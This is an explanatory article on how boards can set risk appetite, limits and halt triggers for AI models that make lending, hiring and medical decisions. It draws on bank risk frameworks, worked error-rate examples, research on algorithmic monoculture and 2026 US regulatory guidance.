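# Setting risk appetite for AI systems that make credit, hiring and medical decisions

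## What is risk appetite, and how do banks put it into practice?

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that an organisation agrees in advance to take in pursuit of its aims. The board approves it in a written statement, and managers turn the statement into numerical limits for the parts of the business they run. Banks have developed this practice furthest, largely because their supervisors pressed them to do so after the 2008 financial crisis. Boards now face the same task with AI systems that decide, or largely decide, who gets a loan, a job or a medical treatment.

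Suppose a lender uses a model to decide on applications for personal loans. (The lender and its figures are invented, but the figures are realistic in size.) Out of every 10,000 applicants, the model approves 7,500, of whom 300 fail to repay. It refuses the other 2,500, of whom 1,800 would have repaid. The board has to decide whether to accept those errors, knowing that with a given model the lender can make fewer bad loans only by refusing more applicants who would have repaid. The model also approves 77% of applicants aged 35 and over but 73% of younger ones, and the board must decide how wide that gap may grow before the lender acts. A recession, a new type of customer or a faulty data feed can make a good model unreliable within weeks, so the board also needs to decide in advance what result would make the lender switch the model off. The analyst who sets the model's cut-off score will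 make these choices if the board does not.

### The Financial Stability Board's definitions

Most of the standard vocabulary comes from the Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). The G20 countries set up the Board as an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators. In 2011 it found that few institutions had a risk appetite framework that anyone could measure or act on. A peer review in early 2013 recommended common definitions, because the terms meant different things in different countries and sometimes within one bank.

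Risk capacity, in these principles, is the most risk an institution can take with its present resources before it breaches a constraint. The constraints include capital and liquidity rules, technical infrastructure, staff expertise and obligations to customers. Suppose the lender earns £50 million a year before credit losses and holds £40 million more capital than its regulator requires. It could lose £90 million on bad loans in a year before it broke the capital rules. It may exceed its risk capacity sooner if it breaches another constraint, such as its legal duties to customers, even with its capital intact.

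Risk appetite is the total level and the types of risk that the institution is willing to take within that capacity to carry out its plans. The lender's board sets its appetite for credit losses at £30 million a year, a third of what the firm could survive. The risk appetite statement puts this in writing. It has to contain numbers as well as words, and it should also cover risks that are hard to quantify, such as damage to reputation or unethical practices. Risk limits are the quantitative measures that divide the appetite among business lines, legal entities and particular risks. The risk profile is an assessment of the risk the institution is actually running at a given point in time, and managers compare it with the limits.

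The list deliberately omits "tolerance". A footnote in the principles explains that writers use appetite, tolerance and limit with slightly different meanings, so the Financial Stability Board keeps only appetite and limit for clarity. In *Operational Risk Appetite*, for example, the risk consultant Martin Davies (2018) quotes the International Organization for Standardization's definition of tolerance as a readiness to bear whatever risk is left after treatment, then proposes that it is the amount of risk a system can absorb before it fails. The first definition is close to appetite and the second is close to capacity. HSBC's *Annual Financial Report* (2019) declares "zero tolerance" for one kind of conduct and "no appetite" for another in adjacent lines, with no obvious difference in meaning.

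For a system that produces measurements, the word "tolerance" is most useful in roughly its engineering sense, the range within which a measured result is still acceptable. If a lender expects its model to approve between 72% and 78% of applicants in an ordinary month, that range is a tolerance. The people who run the model need this range every day, though the board may never see it.

### From the board's sentence to a breach

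The lender's board approves this sentence: "We will lend to people on ordinary incomes and accept credit losses of up to £30 million in a year, provided that losses of twice that size would leave us above our capital requirement." The second half is a stress test. Losses of £60 million would use up the year's £50 million of earnings and £10 million of the £40 million in spare capital, so the lender passes.

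The people who approve loans cannot use that sentence as it stands, so the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer split the £30 million among the lender's three businesses.

| Business line | Loans outstanding | Limit on yearly losses | Losses in third quarter, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal loans | £600m | 2.5% (£15m) | 2.7% (£16.2m) |
| Car finance | £900m | 1.0% (£9m) | 0.8% (£7.2m) |
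| Mortgages | £500m | 0.4% (£2m) | 0.2% (£1m) |
| Whole lender | £2,000m | £26m allocated, £30m appetite | £24.4m |

The limits add up to £26 million, which leaves £4 million in reserve. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, asks large banks for this kind of check. Under its 2014 standards, the combined limits of a bank's separate units must not exceed the limits in its appetite statement. The Financial Stability Board advises that limits should be measurable and no more complicated than necessary, and that a bank should not simply copy its competitors' limits or adopt the regulator's ceiling.

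By the time losses reach a limit, the money has gone, so the lender also sets an amber trigger, a lower value at which someone must investigate. The Financial Stability Board's principles don't include coloured triggers, but they do call for managers to act when exposures approach or exceed a limit. For personal loans, the lender's trigger is a yearly loss rate of 2.1%. The rate rises from 1.7% in the first quarter to 2.2% in the second, and the head of personal loans has two weeks to find out why. The cause is customers from a price comparison website that the lender joined the year before. They hold 15% of the loans and have a yearly loss rate of 5%, compared with 1.7% for everyone else. The head of personal loans starts asking applicants from the site for payslips and tells the chief risk officer.

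That is not enough, and in the third quarter the rate is 2.7%, above the limit, so the head of personal loans must submit a breach report. Under the OCC's standards, a large bank must grade the breach by severity and have decided in advance who will be told of a breach of that grade, from the unit's own managers up to the board and the OCC itself. The bank must also describe in writing how it will resolve the breach. Those responsible must face consequences that depend on how large the breach was and whether it has happened before.

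The lender as a whole is still within its appetite, at £24.4 million against £30 million. The head of personal loans points this out and asks to borrow car finance's unused £1.8 million of limit. The Financial Stability Board expressly allows a business line a higher limit if another gives up some of its own and the total stays within the appetite, but the chief risk officer refuses. The excess comes from one group of loans that lose money, and a higher limit would only allow more of them. The lender has set its red trigger for personal loans, the value at which someone must call a halt, at the limit itself, so the model stops approving applicants from the website that day. Other applicants are unaffected. The board receives the report, the reason for the refusal and a date by which the loss rate should be back under 2.5%.

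Fewer American banks may have to work this way in future. The 2014 standards apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and the OCC (2025) has proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion. The change would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight, according to the law firm Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that in August 2026 the OCC and another bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, also told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. Those risks clearly include credit losses but may not include unfair refusals.

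### Operational risk and the impact tolerance

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as fraud and floods. It includes much of what can go wrong with a decision model. Davies points out that companies with poor credit ratings pay more interest, so an investor earns something for taking on their credit risk. A bank earns no such return for the risk that its software fails. *Principles for Sound Management of Operational Risk (PSMOR)* (2023), a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, describes operational risk as inherent in every banking product, process and system, so a board that wanted none would have to close the bank.

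Banks have found it hard to say how much operational risk to accept. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for banks, published principles on operational risk in 2003 and revised them in 2011 and 2021. The 2021 revision followed a 2014 review that found banks had not adequately put several of the principles into practice. Appetite and tolerance for operational risk were one of the four problem areas, according to *Key changes to PSMOR and what they mean for operational risk*, an article from ORX, an association of operational risk managers.

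O'Reilly's *The Operational Risk Framework* lists the usual instruments: records of past losses, self-assessments in which each business rates its own controls, scenario analysis, and key risk indicators. Thresholds are easy to apply to loss records. The lender might log every incident that costs more than £10,000, report any above £250,000 to the chief risk officer within a day, and limit total losses for the year to £3 million.

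A key risk indicator is a measurement that tends to move before losses arrive. For a credit model, one suitable indicator is the share of applications that reach it with the income field blank. Suppose this share is normally 0.5%, and the lender sets the amber trigger at 2% and the red trigger at 5%. On a Tuesday the share reaches 2.6%. The data team investigates and finds that a supplier has renamed a field, so the model treats a missing income as zero and refuses the applicant. By Thursday the share is 6%, and the lender moves every application with a blank income from the model to staff. The problem showed up only in the indicator and not in the loss database, because the people harmed were the applicants the model refused between Tuesday and Thursday.

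In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2022) also requires banks and insurers to list their important business services, meaning services to outsiders that could endanger the firm or, for the largest firms, the financial system if they failed. For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, which is the longest disruption it will accept. The tolerance must include a length of time, and firms can add other measures, such as the number of transactions interrupted. To set the length of time, a firm imagines the service being down for one day, then two, and so on, until it reaches the point where real danger begins. If that happens at five days, the tolerance must be within five days.

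When setting an impact tolerance, a firm must assume that the disruption has already happened and ignore its cause and probability. Risk appetite, by contrast, takes into account both the likelihood of an event and the harm it would do, as the Prudential Regulation Authority (2022) explains, so a bank may accept small failures often but large ones very rarely. An impact tolerance is a fixed limit at a high level of harm. A severe outage will probably push a firm outside its risk appetite while it remains within its impact tolerance. International usage is similar to British usage. The consultancy Protiviti quotes the Basel Committee's term "tolerance for disruption", which means the disruption a bank will accept across a range of severe but plausible scenarios.

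Many firms have to set two tolerances for one service, because the Financial Conduct Authority, which protects customers, has its own definition: the point at which a disruption would cause clients intolerable harm. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2021), 25 of the 48 respondents to the draft rules objected to having two figures, but the regulators kept them. In an example from the final guidance, a firm that holds securities for fund managers judges that losing the service would harm customers after six hours and put the firm's own safety in doubt after eight. The firm may build its systems around the six-hour figure as long as it has considered both. The regulator adds that the customer figure will not always be the shorter one.

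The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when the firm cannot vouch for the data behind it, so an impact tolerance does not oblige a firm to keep a bad service running. The regulator also treats a service that is available but unreliable as outside its tolerance, which fairly describes a credit model that reads blanks as zeros. If a lender counts loan decisions as an important service and sets a tolerance of three working days, whoever halts the model knows how long staff have to resume decisions by hand. Firms had until March 2022 to set their impact tolerances and until March 2025 to show that they could stay within them.

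### Who does what

The board approves the risk appetite statement and the framework around it, but does not have to draft them alone. Under the Financial Stability Board's scheme, the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer draft them with the board. At some institutions, managers approve the statement and the board only "receives" or "notes" it. The Financial Stability Board has observed that boards tend to understand the statement better when they approve it, and suggests that supervisors read the minutes for signs that the board approved it without scrutiny. British boards must also approve impact tolerances, though the Prudential Regulation Authority does not expect every director to be a technical expert.

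The chief executive is accountable to the board for the whole arrangement, particularly for whether breaches are identified in time, and defines which breaches are serious enough to report to the board and the supervisor. The heads of the business lines are responsible for the risks their businesses take. They monitor their own limits, report breaches promptly to the chief risk officer, and must not interfere with the risk staff. The OCC calls these businesses front line units and defines the term broadly to include any unit that provides technology to the others and is accountable for a risk. Under that definition, the team that builds and runs a credit model would normally be part of the front line, along with the people who sell the loans, and could not act as the independent check on its own work.

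That check is the job of the independent risk staff under the chief risk officer. They monitor the limits themselves and report to the board at least once a quarter. To protect them, the OCC's standards bar front line executives from overseeing them and require the board or its risk committee to decide the appointment, removal and pay of their head. The risk staff must also tell the board when their view of a material risk differs from the chief executive's.

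Internal audit is independent of both groups and checks both. At least once a year it assesses whether the framework works, including whether the bank noticed breaches and reported them upward. Suppose the head of personal loans had withheld the third-quarter figure. The risk staff should have seen it in their own monitoring. If the chief executive had then asked them not to report it, they would have had to go to the board. If they had missed the figure, the auditors should have found it, though perhaps months late. Both sets of standards also ask banks to consider risk limits when they set pay, so that pay encourages staff to follow the framework. Whether people behave this way when a limit would reduce profit is disputed.

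### The two ways a yes-or-no decision goes wrong

A lender can err by approving someone who will not repay or by refusing someone who would have repaid (a wrongful refusal). Here are the lender's 10,000 applicants again, with both errors shown.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 7,200 | 300 | 7,500 |
| Refused | 1,800 | 700 | 2,500 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

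The base rate is how common the predicted outcome is in a group. Here the model predicts default, and 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants would default, so the base rate is 10%. Sensitivity is the share of those 1,000 people whom the model flags. It flags 700, so sensitivity is 70%. Specificity is the share of the 9,000 people who would repay whom the model doesn't flag. It doesn't flag 7,200 of them, so specificity is 80%. The selection rate is the share of all applicants who get the loan, which is 7,500 of 10,000, or 75%.

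The terms come from medicine. A test for a disease has high sensitivity if it flags most of the people who are ill, and high specificity if it seldom flags the healthy. An ill patient whom the test fails to flag is a missed case. Statisticians call the two errors false positives and false negatives, but which is which depends on what the model predicts. A wrongful refusal is a false positive for a model that predicts default, but a false negative for a hiring model that predicts good performance.

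The total number of errors is a poor guide to which lending policy is better. The lender's model is wrong about 2,100 applicants out of 10,000, an error rate of 21%. A lender that approved everybody would be wrong about only the 1,000 who default, an error rate of 10%, but it would lose far more money. A board that caps "errors" without saying which kind can end up favouring the worse policy.

There is also a trade-off between the two errors. Suppose the lender raises its cut-off score, so that sensitivity rises to 85% and specificity falls to 65%. Bad loans fall from 300 to 150, but wrongful refusals rise from 1,800 to 3,150. The lender therefore refuses nine more good customers for each bad loan it avoids. The board must judge whether that is worthwhile, because it cannot be calculated from the model.

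It is easy to overlook how much base rates affect results. If 1% of patients have a disease, and a test for it has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, then among 10,000 patients it flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 990 of the 9,900 who are not, so about eleven in twelve alarms are false. Base rates also explain the gap between the lender's age groups. Suppose half the applicants are under 35, and 14% of them default, compared with 6% of the rest. A model with the same sensitivity and specificity for both groups will approve 73% of the younger applicants and 77% of the older ones.

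In hiring, the number of vacancies often fixes the selection rate before any model runs. An employer with 50 posts and 1,000 applicants can select 5%. If 200 of the applicants would have done the job well, the employer will wrongly refuse at least 150 of them, however good the model is.

A real lender could not fill in the whole table. Its accounts would eventually show that 300 of its 7,500 borrowers had defaulted, but it would have to estimate the 1,800 wrongful refusals, because the 2,500 applicants it refused never had a loan to repay.

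## How far does financial practice carry over to AI decisions?

Most of the tools banks use for credit and operational risk have a counterpart for a model that makes lending, hiring or medical decisions.

| Financial practice | Counterpart for an AI system | What the two share |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-loss limit: yearly losses on personal loans stay below 2.5% | Error limit: a screening model misses no more than 10% of patients who have the disease | A ceiling on a bad result that the organisation expects and accepts in return for a benefit |
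| Key risk indicator: the share of applications with a blank income field | Drift measure: how far this month's applicants differ from the people in the training data | A measurement that tends to move before the harm shows up |
| Impact tolerance: loan decisions resume within three working days | Longest acceptable halt: staff take over before the queue does serious harm | A time limit that assumes the failure has already happened |
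| Trading stop: trading ceases when losses or prices pass a set level | System halt: the model stops deciding when a measured result passes a set level | A rule agreed in calm conditions, so that nobody has to argue the case in a crisis |

APRA (2026), the Australian supervisor of banks, insurers and pension funds, expects boards to keep their use of AI consistent with their risk appetite, with defined triggers for action when a system does not work as expected. It also wants a credible fallback wherever AI supports critical operations. But in its letter, which followed a review of large firms in late 2025, APRA criticises a tendency to treat AI as "just another technology". Firms relied on occasional checks of samples, and few monitored their models continuously for bias or drift (a change over time in the data, or in how the data relate to outcomes, that can make a model less accurate).

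The lower three rows of the table carry over with little change, since a faulty model and a faulty payment system need much the same alarms and stand-in staff. The top row is harder to carry over because a limit on credit losses depends on features of money that errors about people lack. Risk managers can fairly reply that credit risk is only one branch of their subject, and that operational risk, conduct risk (the risk that a firm's behaviour harms its customers) and patient safety already deal with harm to outsiders. The strength of that reply depends on which difference between credit losses and errors about people is being considered.

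### Harm that falls on someone else

The lender bears the loss when its personal loans go bad. Its shareholders chose that risk and earn interest for taking it, and a board that sets the limit too high will see the losses in its own accounts. A wrongful refusal costs the lender only some profit, while the applicant, who never agreed to any error rate, may go without the car they need to get to work. Left to its own incentives, the lender will control bad loans much more tightly than wrongful refusals. In a hospital, too, the patient bears most of the harm from a missed case.

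A bank's losses can also fall on outsiders, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. The Financial Stability Board wrote its principles partly to reduce moral hazard, the temptation to take risks when somebody else will bear the losses. Under the principles, a board should also consider customers' interests when it sets its risk appetite and limits. The examples given are depositors and policyholders, who already have a contract with the firm. A refused applicant has no contract and would have to be counted among "other customers and stakeholders". The risk managers' reply therefore holds in principle, since a board is free to limit harm to outsiders, but someone has to add refused applicants to the list of people it considers because they will not appear in the accounts.

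Capital is a bigger difference. The lender can lose £30 million, rebuild the sum from later earnings and carry on. A hospital can compensate a patient whose cancer it missed, but it cannot give back the months in which the tumour was treatable. Risk capacity therefore has no natural equivalent for missed cases. A hospital could calculate how many claims its insurance would cover, but that would not help it decide how many missed cases are acceptable.

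Operational risk management and patient safety rely on prevention and quick detection rather than reserves, and this approach does carry over to AI decisions. Suppose a model reads 400 scans a day, four of which show a disease, and a software fault cuts its sensitivity from 90% to 60%. The fault adds about 1.2 missed cases a day. If the hospital notices after ten days, 12 more patients go undiagnosed; if it notices after 90 days, 108 do. A board that limits only the error rate sets no limit on detection time, which may be easier to control.

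Some errors can also be corrected elsewhere. A person whom one model fails can ask another doctor or switch banks, as Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) note in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. Going elsewhere only helps if the second doctor or bank doesn't make the same mistake.

### Harms that do not add up

The Financial Stability Board asks for measures of loss that a firm can add together and split up again. The lender did this when it divided its risk appetite among its three businesses. It can't do the same with its model's errors, because the 300 bad loans, 1,800 wrongful refusals and four-point gap in approvals between age groups have no common unit.

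The board can choose how many wrongful refusals are as serious as one bad loan, but which cut-off is better then depends on that choice. Suppose it chooses six and scores each cut-off on that basis, with lower scores being better. The present cut-off, with 300 bad loans and 1,800 wrongful refusals, scores 3,600 (300 × 6 + 1,800). The stricter cut-off, with 150 bad loans and 3,150 wrongful refusals, scores 4,050, so the present one is better. If the board chooses twelve instead, the scores are 5,400 and 4,950, and the stricter cut-off is better. The board cannot settle whether six or twelve is right by collecting more data, and it has yet to put any value on the age gap.

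A bank can also reasonably offset a bad year in personal loans with a good one in car finance, but fair results for some job applicants don't make up for unfair results for others. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for many employers using online games. With all the jobs pooled, the selection rate of every racial group was more than 80% of the highest group's, the level below which American regulators may investigate. But when jobs were examined separately, Black applicants fell below that level by a statistically significant margin in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, and about a quarter of their applications went to those positions.

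Financial firms face the same difficulty with conduct risk and have not solved it. The Financial Stability Board accepts qualitative assessments for risks that are hard to measure, which is sensible but gives boards no way to weigh one kind of harm against another. The best a board can do is probably to set a separate limit for each kind of error and each important group, and give up the single total that makes risk appetite convenient for credit losses.

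### Outcomes that nobody sees

Banks eventually learn of their credit losses, and a trader who decides against buying a share can look up its price a month later to see what the decision cost. But a lender has no such record for an applicant it refused, and an employer rarely learns how a rejected candidate would have done. Missed diagnoses are somewhat easier to discover, because the patient will often develop symptoms and seek care again, though perhaps a year later and at a different hospital.

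Lenders can't observe how refused applicants would have repaid, so they estimate it from approved applicants who resemble them, a practice called reject inference. The estimates are least reliable when the model underrates one type of applicant and the lender refuses nearly all of them. The lender most needs the estimates then, but has hardly any similar borrowers to learn from, so the error can persist for years.

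Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, use the "multi-armed bandit" problem to analyse how a decision-maker can wrongly give up on a good option. A gambler choosing between several slot machines sees only the payout of the one they play. If they always choose the machine with the best record so far, they may abandon the best one after a few unlucky pulls and never discover the mistake. Similarly, a recruitment site may stop showing a good candidate because the first few recruiters happened to scroll past.

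The remedy is to take some chances deliberately. Suppose the lender approves 100 of its 2,500 refused applicants at random. About 28 will default, and at £4,000 each they will cost the lender £112,000, less than 1% of the £15 million limit for personal loans. In return, the lender can directly estimate, to within about nine percentage points, the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that firms will do much of this unprompted, because the cost comes now and the benefit later. A board could overcome that by including a budget for learning in its risk appetite. A hospital can do something similar at no risk to patients by having a doctor reread a random sample of the scans that the model passed as clear.

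The comparison with operational risk and patient safety is weakest for wrongful refusals. Both fields rely heavily on incident reports, but a wrongful refusal looks exactly like a correct one and is therefore likely to go unreported.

### One model, many decisions

Loan officers have different blind spots, so an applicant whom one officer misjudges may do better with another, whereas a single model will make the same mistake about every similar applicant. Banks call this problem concentration risk. The Financial Stability Board asks them to limit their exposure to any one borrower, industry or country, and to consider how risks compound one another. A board can apply the same thinking to its own model, but it has much less control over algorithmic monoculture, in which many firms rely on the same or similar algorithms.

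Sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of the firms' own decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the highest candidate left on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own recruiter would have given an independent opinion and might have spotted someone the algorithm underrated.

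Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled two competing firms that each choose between the same hiring algorithm and human recruiters. They proved that, under two conditions on the errors in the rankings, there is always some level of algorithm accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet the two hires are worse on average than if both firms had used recruiters. The losses in their examples are small. One is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, average quality falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, and it never occurs in one standard model of ranking.

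Later theory is also fairly reassuring for employers. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related model and concludes that the overall danger does not seem serious. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms can do much better if they account for their rivals' behaviour instead of all interviewing the same top scorers.

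Applicants have more at stake. Toups and colleagues imagine three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten excellent candidates. If all three reject the same two, those two have no chance of a job at any of them. If no candidate is rejected more than once, everyone still has at least two chances. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases, so a board can't tell from its own company's figures which case applies.

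Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenisation. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If two lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of good applicants and their errors are independent, both would be expected to refuse the same 4%. If the actual figure is 12%, the ratio is 3.

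They tested whether shared training data raises the ratio, using records of 1,000 German credit contracts and American census data on 3.6 million people. They trained sets of models either on one common sample or on separate samples from the same source, and averaged the results over 25 trials. Models trained on a common sample generally failed the same people more often, even though average error rates were almost identical. The models in a set predicted different things about a person, such as employment and health insurance, so the test does not closely match several lenders judging one application. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects.

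Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems for recognising speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of a text. In all eleven datasets, three competing systems failed on the same items more often than expected by chance. When one system improved, only 10% of the improvement came on items that both others had got wrong. On a set of skin images, however, dermatologists' results were more alike than those of the models.

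The best evidence from real decisions is the pymetrics data, which cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If the recommendations had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 42%, the figure would have been about 3%. Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, about 21 (4%) were recommended for none. Bommasani and colleagues (2026) also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But in a simulation where people applied only for jobs connected to their earlier choices, they needed 25 applications to cut the chance of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

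These figures probably overstate the effect of sharing a vendor. The researchers could not measure how suitable the applicants were, and many firms will reject a weak candidate whether or not they share a vendor. They point out that rejections were close to independent in an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. But those fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, so the experiment can't show how much of the pattern at pymetrics comes from real differences between people.

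Buying from different vendors may not help much if they all use large language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 of these models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, and more accurate models shared more errors. In a simulation of 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants independently. Some of those rejected everywhere may have been poor candidates.

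Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, traced part of the overlap to post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. They asked ten models to choose between pairs of invented candidates in 76 occupations. Post-training made the models better at selecting on skills, but the share of candidates whom all ten rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, that share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of bias against older applicants.

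Hedden and Raghavan think the worry about exclusion is overstated. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will not get one whether or not the employers share an algorithm, and a single algorithm may be easier to check for discrimination. They concede that a shared algorithm shuts out more people if every firm hires anyone above a fixed score. This matters outside hiring because a lender usually approves everyone above its cut-off and a hospital has no quota of diagnoses, so a shared error can increase the total number of people refused or missed. In hiring, a shared model also helps people who cannot apply widely, because it reduces the advantage of sending many applications. Kim and colleagues found that sending 30 applications instead of one made a person seven times as likely to get a job when firms chose at random, but only twice as likely when they all used one model.

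Existing financial practice covers only part of the problem that arises when many firms use the same AI model. APRA found that some firms depended heavily on a single AI provider and that few had a tested way to leave. Its concern is whether a firm can keep operating, which a firm can do while refusing the same people as its competitors. Only a vendor or a regulator could count those people, but a board can ask its vendor how many competitors use the same model. It can also run an unrelated model over a sample of refusals to see how many that model would have approved.

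### Why "zero tolerance" cannot be a limit

Banks declare zero tolerance for bribery, which makes sense because staff can choose not to pay bribes. They cannot choose to make only correct predictions. If a board declares zero tolerance for one type of prediction error because the harm falls on outsiders or is permanent, it accepts any amount of the other type. The lender could be certain of no bad loans only by refusing everyone, including the 9,000 applicants who would have repaid. A hospital could be certain of no missed cases only by flagging all 10,000 patients, 9,900 of whom are healthy.

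A limit of zero also can't warn managers that a model is getting worse. The model breaches it almost at once and stays in breach, so managers either shut the system down for good or learn to ignore the limit and miss a real deterioration. A limit of zero disparity between groups has the same flaw. Suppose a lender receives 500 applications a month from each of two groups and approves 75% of both in the long run. By chance alone, their approval rates will differ by two percentage points or more in almost half of all months. A clean record also doesn't prove that the true error rate is zero. If a model catches a disease in all of the first 300 patients who have it, its long-run rate of missed cases could still be as high as 1%.

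A risk appetite statement can use "zero tolerance" for things that people control. A board can refuse to tolerate anyone hiding a breach, running an unapproved model or overriding a halt, and it can require staff to investigate every missed cancer they learn of. But it needs to set a limit above zero for the errors themselves, such as missed cancers.

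## What do regulators and company law ask of boards?

Regulators agree that boards should control the risks from AI, but they disagree about whether AI should have its own risk appetite. A bank could instead rely on the appetites it already has for credit, operational and compliance risk (the risk of breaking a law or regulation). In October 2026 Singapore's central bank asked boards to set a clear risk appetite as part of overseeing AI. Four weeks later an American regulator told its examiners that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for AI.

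### The case for and against a separate appetite

Opponents of a separate risk appetite for AI regard AI as a cause of losses, not a type of loss. The lender's model decides every personal loan, so every bad personal loan is both a credit loss and an AI loss. If the board set a £10 million limit on AI losses alongside its £15 million limit on personal loan losses, £12 million of bad loans in a year would breach the AI limit but not the personal loan limit. The head of personal loans could get back under the AI limit by handing decisions to staff, even if the staff made worse decisions.

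Supporters worry that the existing appetites can miss a failure whose effects are spread across several areas. Suppose the lender uses one vendor's language model to read payslips, sort complaints and shortlist job applicants. The vendor updates the model, which begins to misread documents with unusual layouts. Over the next few months, the errors add £300,000 of bad loans and £80,000 of staff time spent on mishandled complaints, and 40 good job applicants miss an interview. The bad loans use up 2% of the limit for personal loans, the staff time is a small fraction of the £3 million limit on operational losses, and no limit covers job applicants. None of these effects reaches an amber trigger, so nobody looks for the common cause.

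A compromise is to leave losses in their present categories and write AI limits only for what those categories miss. The lender might cap the share of its decisions that depend on one vendor's model, or the number of months a model may run without an independent check. The lender would not add these limits into a total, so it would not count any loss twice.

### American bank regulators

On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced the guidance on models that the Federal Reserve and the OCC had issued in 2011. The Federal Reserve published the new guidance as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2, and the OCC announced it to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13. The guidance covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, which would include the lender's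 default model. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Each bank sets its own performance thresholds, and the regulators suggest no figure for them and no point at which a bank should switch a model off. The bank compares its model's predictions with what happened, and if the errors persist outside the thresholds, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Suppose a bank expects 4% of approved applicants to default, sets a threshold of 5%, and sees 5.5% for three quarters in a row. Recalibrating the model would mean raising its predicted default rates to match the results, and some applicants who would previously have got a loan would then miss the cut-off. This check covers only approved applicants.

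Under the 2011 guidance, directors were to ensure that model risk stayed within their tolerance. The passage on roles in the 2026 text calls for clear responsibilities but assigns none to the board. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators also narrowed the definition of model risk. In 2011 it was the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs, but it now covers only adverse *financial* consequences. Under that definition, a wrongful refusal counts only if it costs the bank money, for example through lost interest or a fine. Banks also judge a model's importance partly by the size of the portfolio it affects, so a bank might treat the model that screens its job applicants as immaterial.

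This supports the case for separate AI limits, because a bank that relies on its model risk framework may have no limit on harm to applicants. The worry about common causes is less justified here, because the regulators recommend that banks assess model risk in aggregate as well as model by model, and look for models that share data, assumptions or methods.

The guidance is not binding. A bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for ignoring it, but regulators may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. Banks may well follow it anyway. An opinion article in American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, classed the 2011 guidance as a rule although it was labelled guidance, and predicts that examiners will keep asking questions.

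SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. Suppose a lender uses a language model to summarise applicants' bank statements and feeds the summaries into a statistical model that predicts default. The guidance applies only to the statistical model, though a mistake in a summary can just as easily cause a wrongful refusal. For excluded systems, the regulators refer banks to their own risk management practices. The regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI. The American Banker article argues that the OCC was right to remove a framework that did not fit language models but took a risk by not replacing it. The OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models at the same time.

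The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners issued on 4 November, fills part of that gap. Its title follows an executive order under which federal agencies now call AI "Super Intelligence". The OCC defines the term to cover everything that federal law already defined as artificial intelligence, so it includes ordinary systems and does not imply that they outperform people.

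The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and it does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI or to add up their AI risk. In its view, AI can create or increase risks in existing categories, such as credit and compliance, and a bank should measure AI's contribution within each. The OCC also notes that a board and senior managers may establish a separate appetite, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

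The framework gives more weight to people outside the bank than SR 26-2 does. Morrison Foerster reports that when a bank classifies its AI systems by risk, it may consider the effect on customers and whether a decision can be reversed. Technical sophistication matters less. The OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. Under SR 26-2, the simple agent would probably not count as a model at all. By the same logic, a basic scorecard that refuses loan applicants on its own needs tighter limits than an advanced chatbot that tells customers when branches open. The OCC also suggests monitoring for rare events that could do serious harm, which average error rates can hide.

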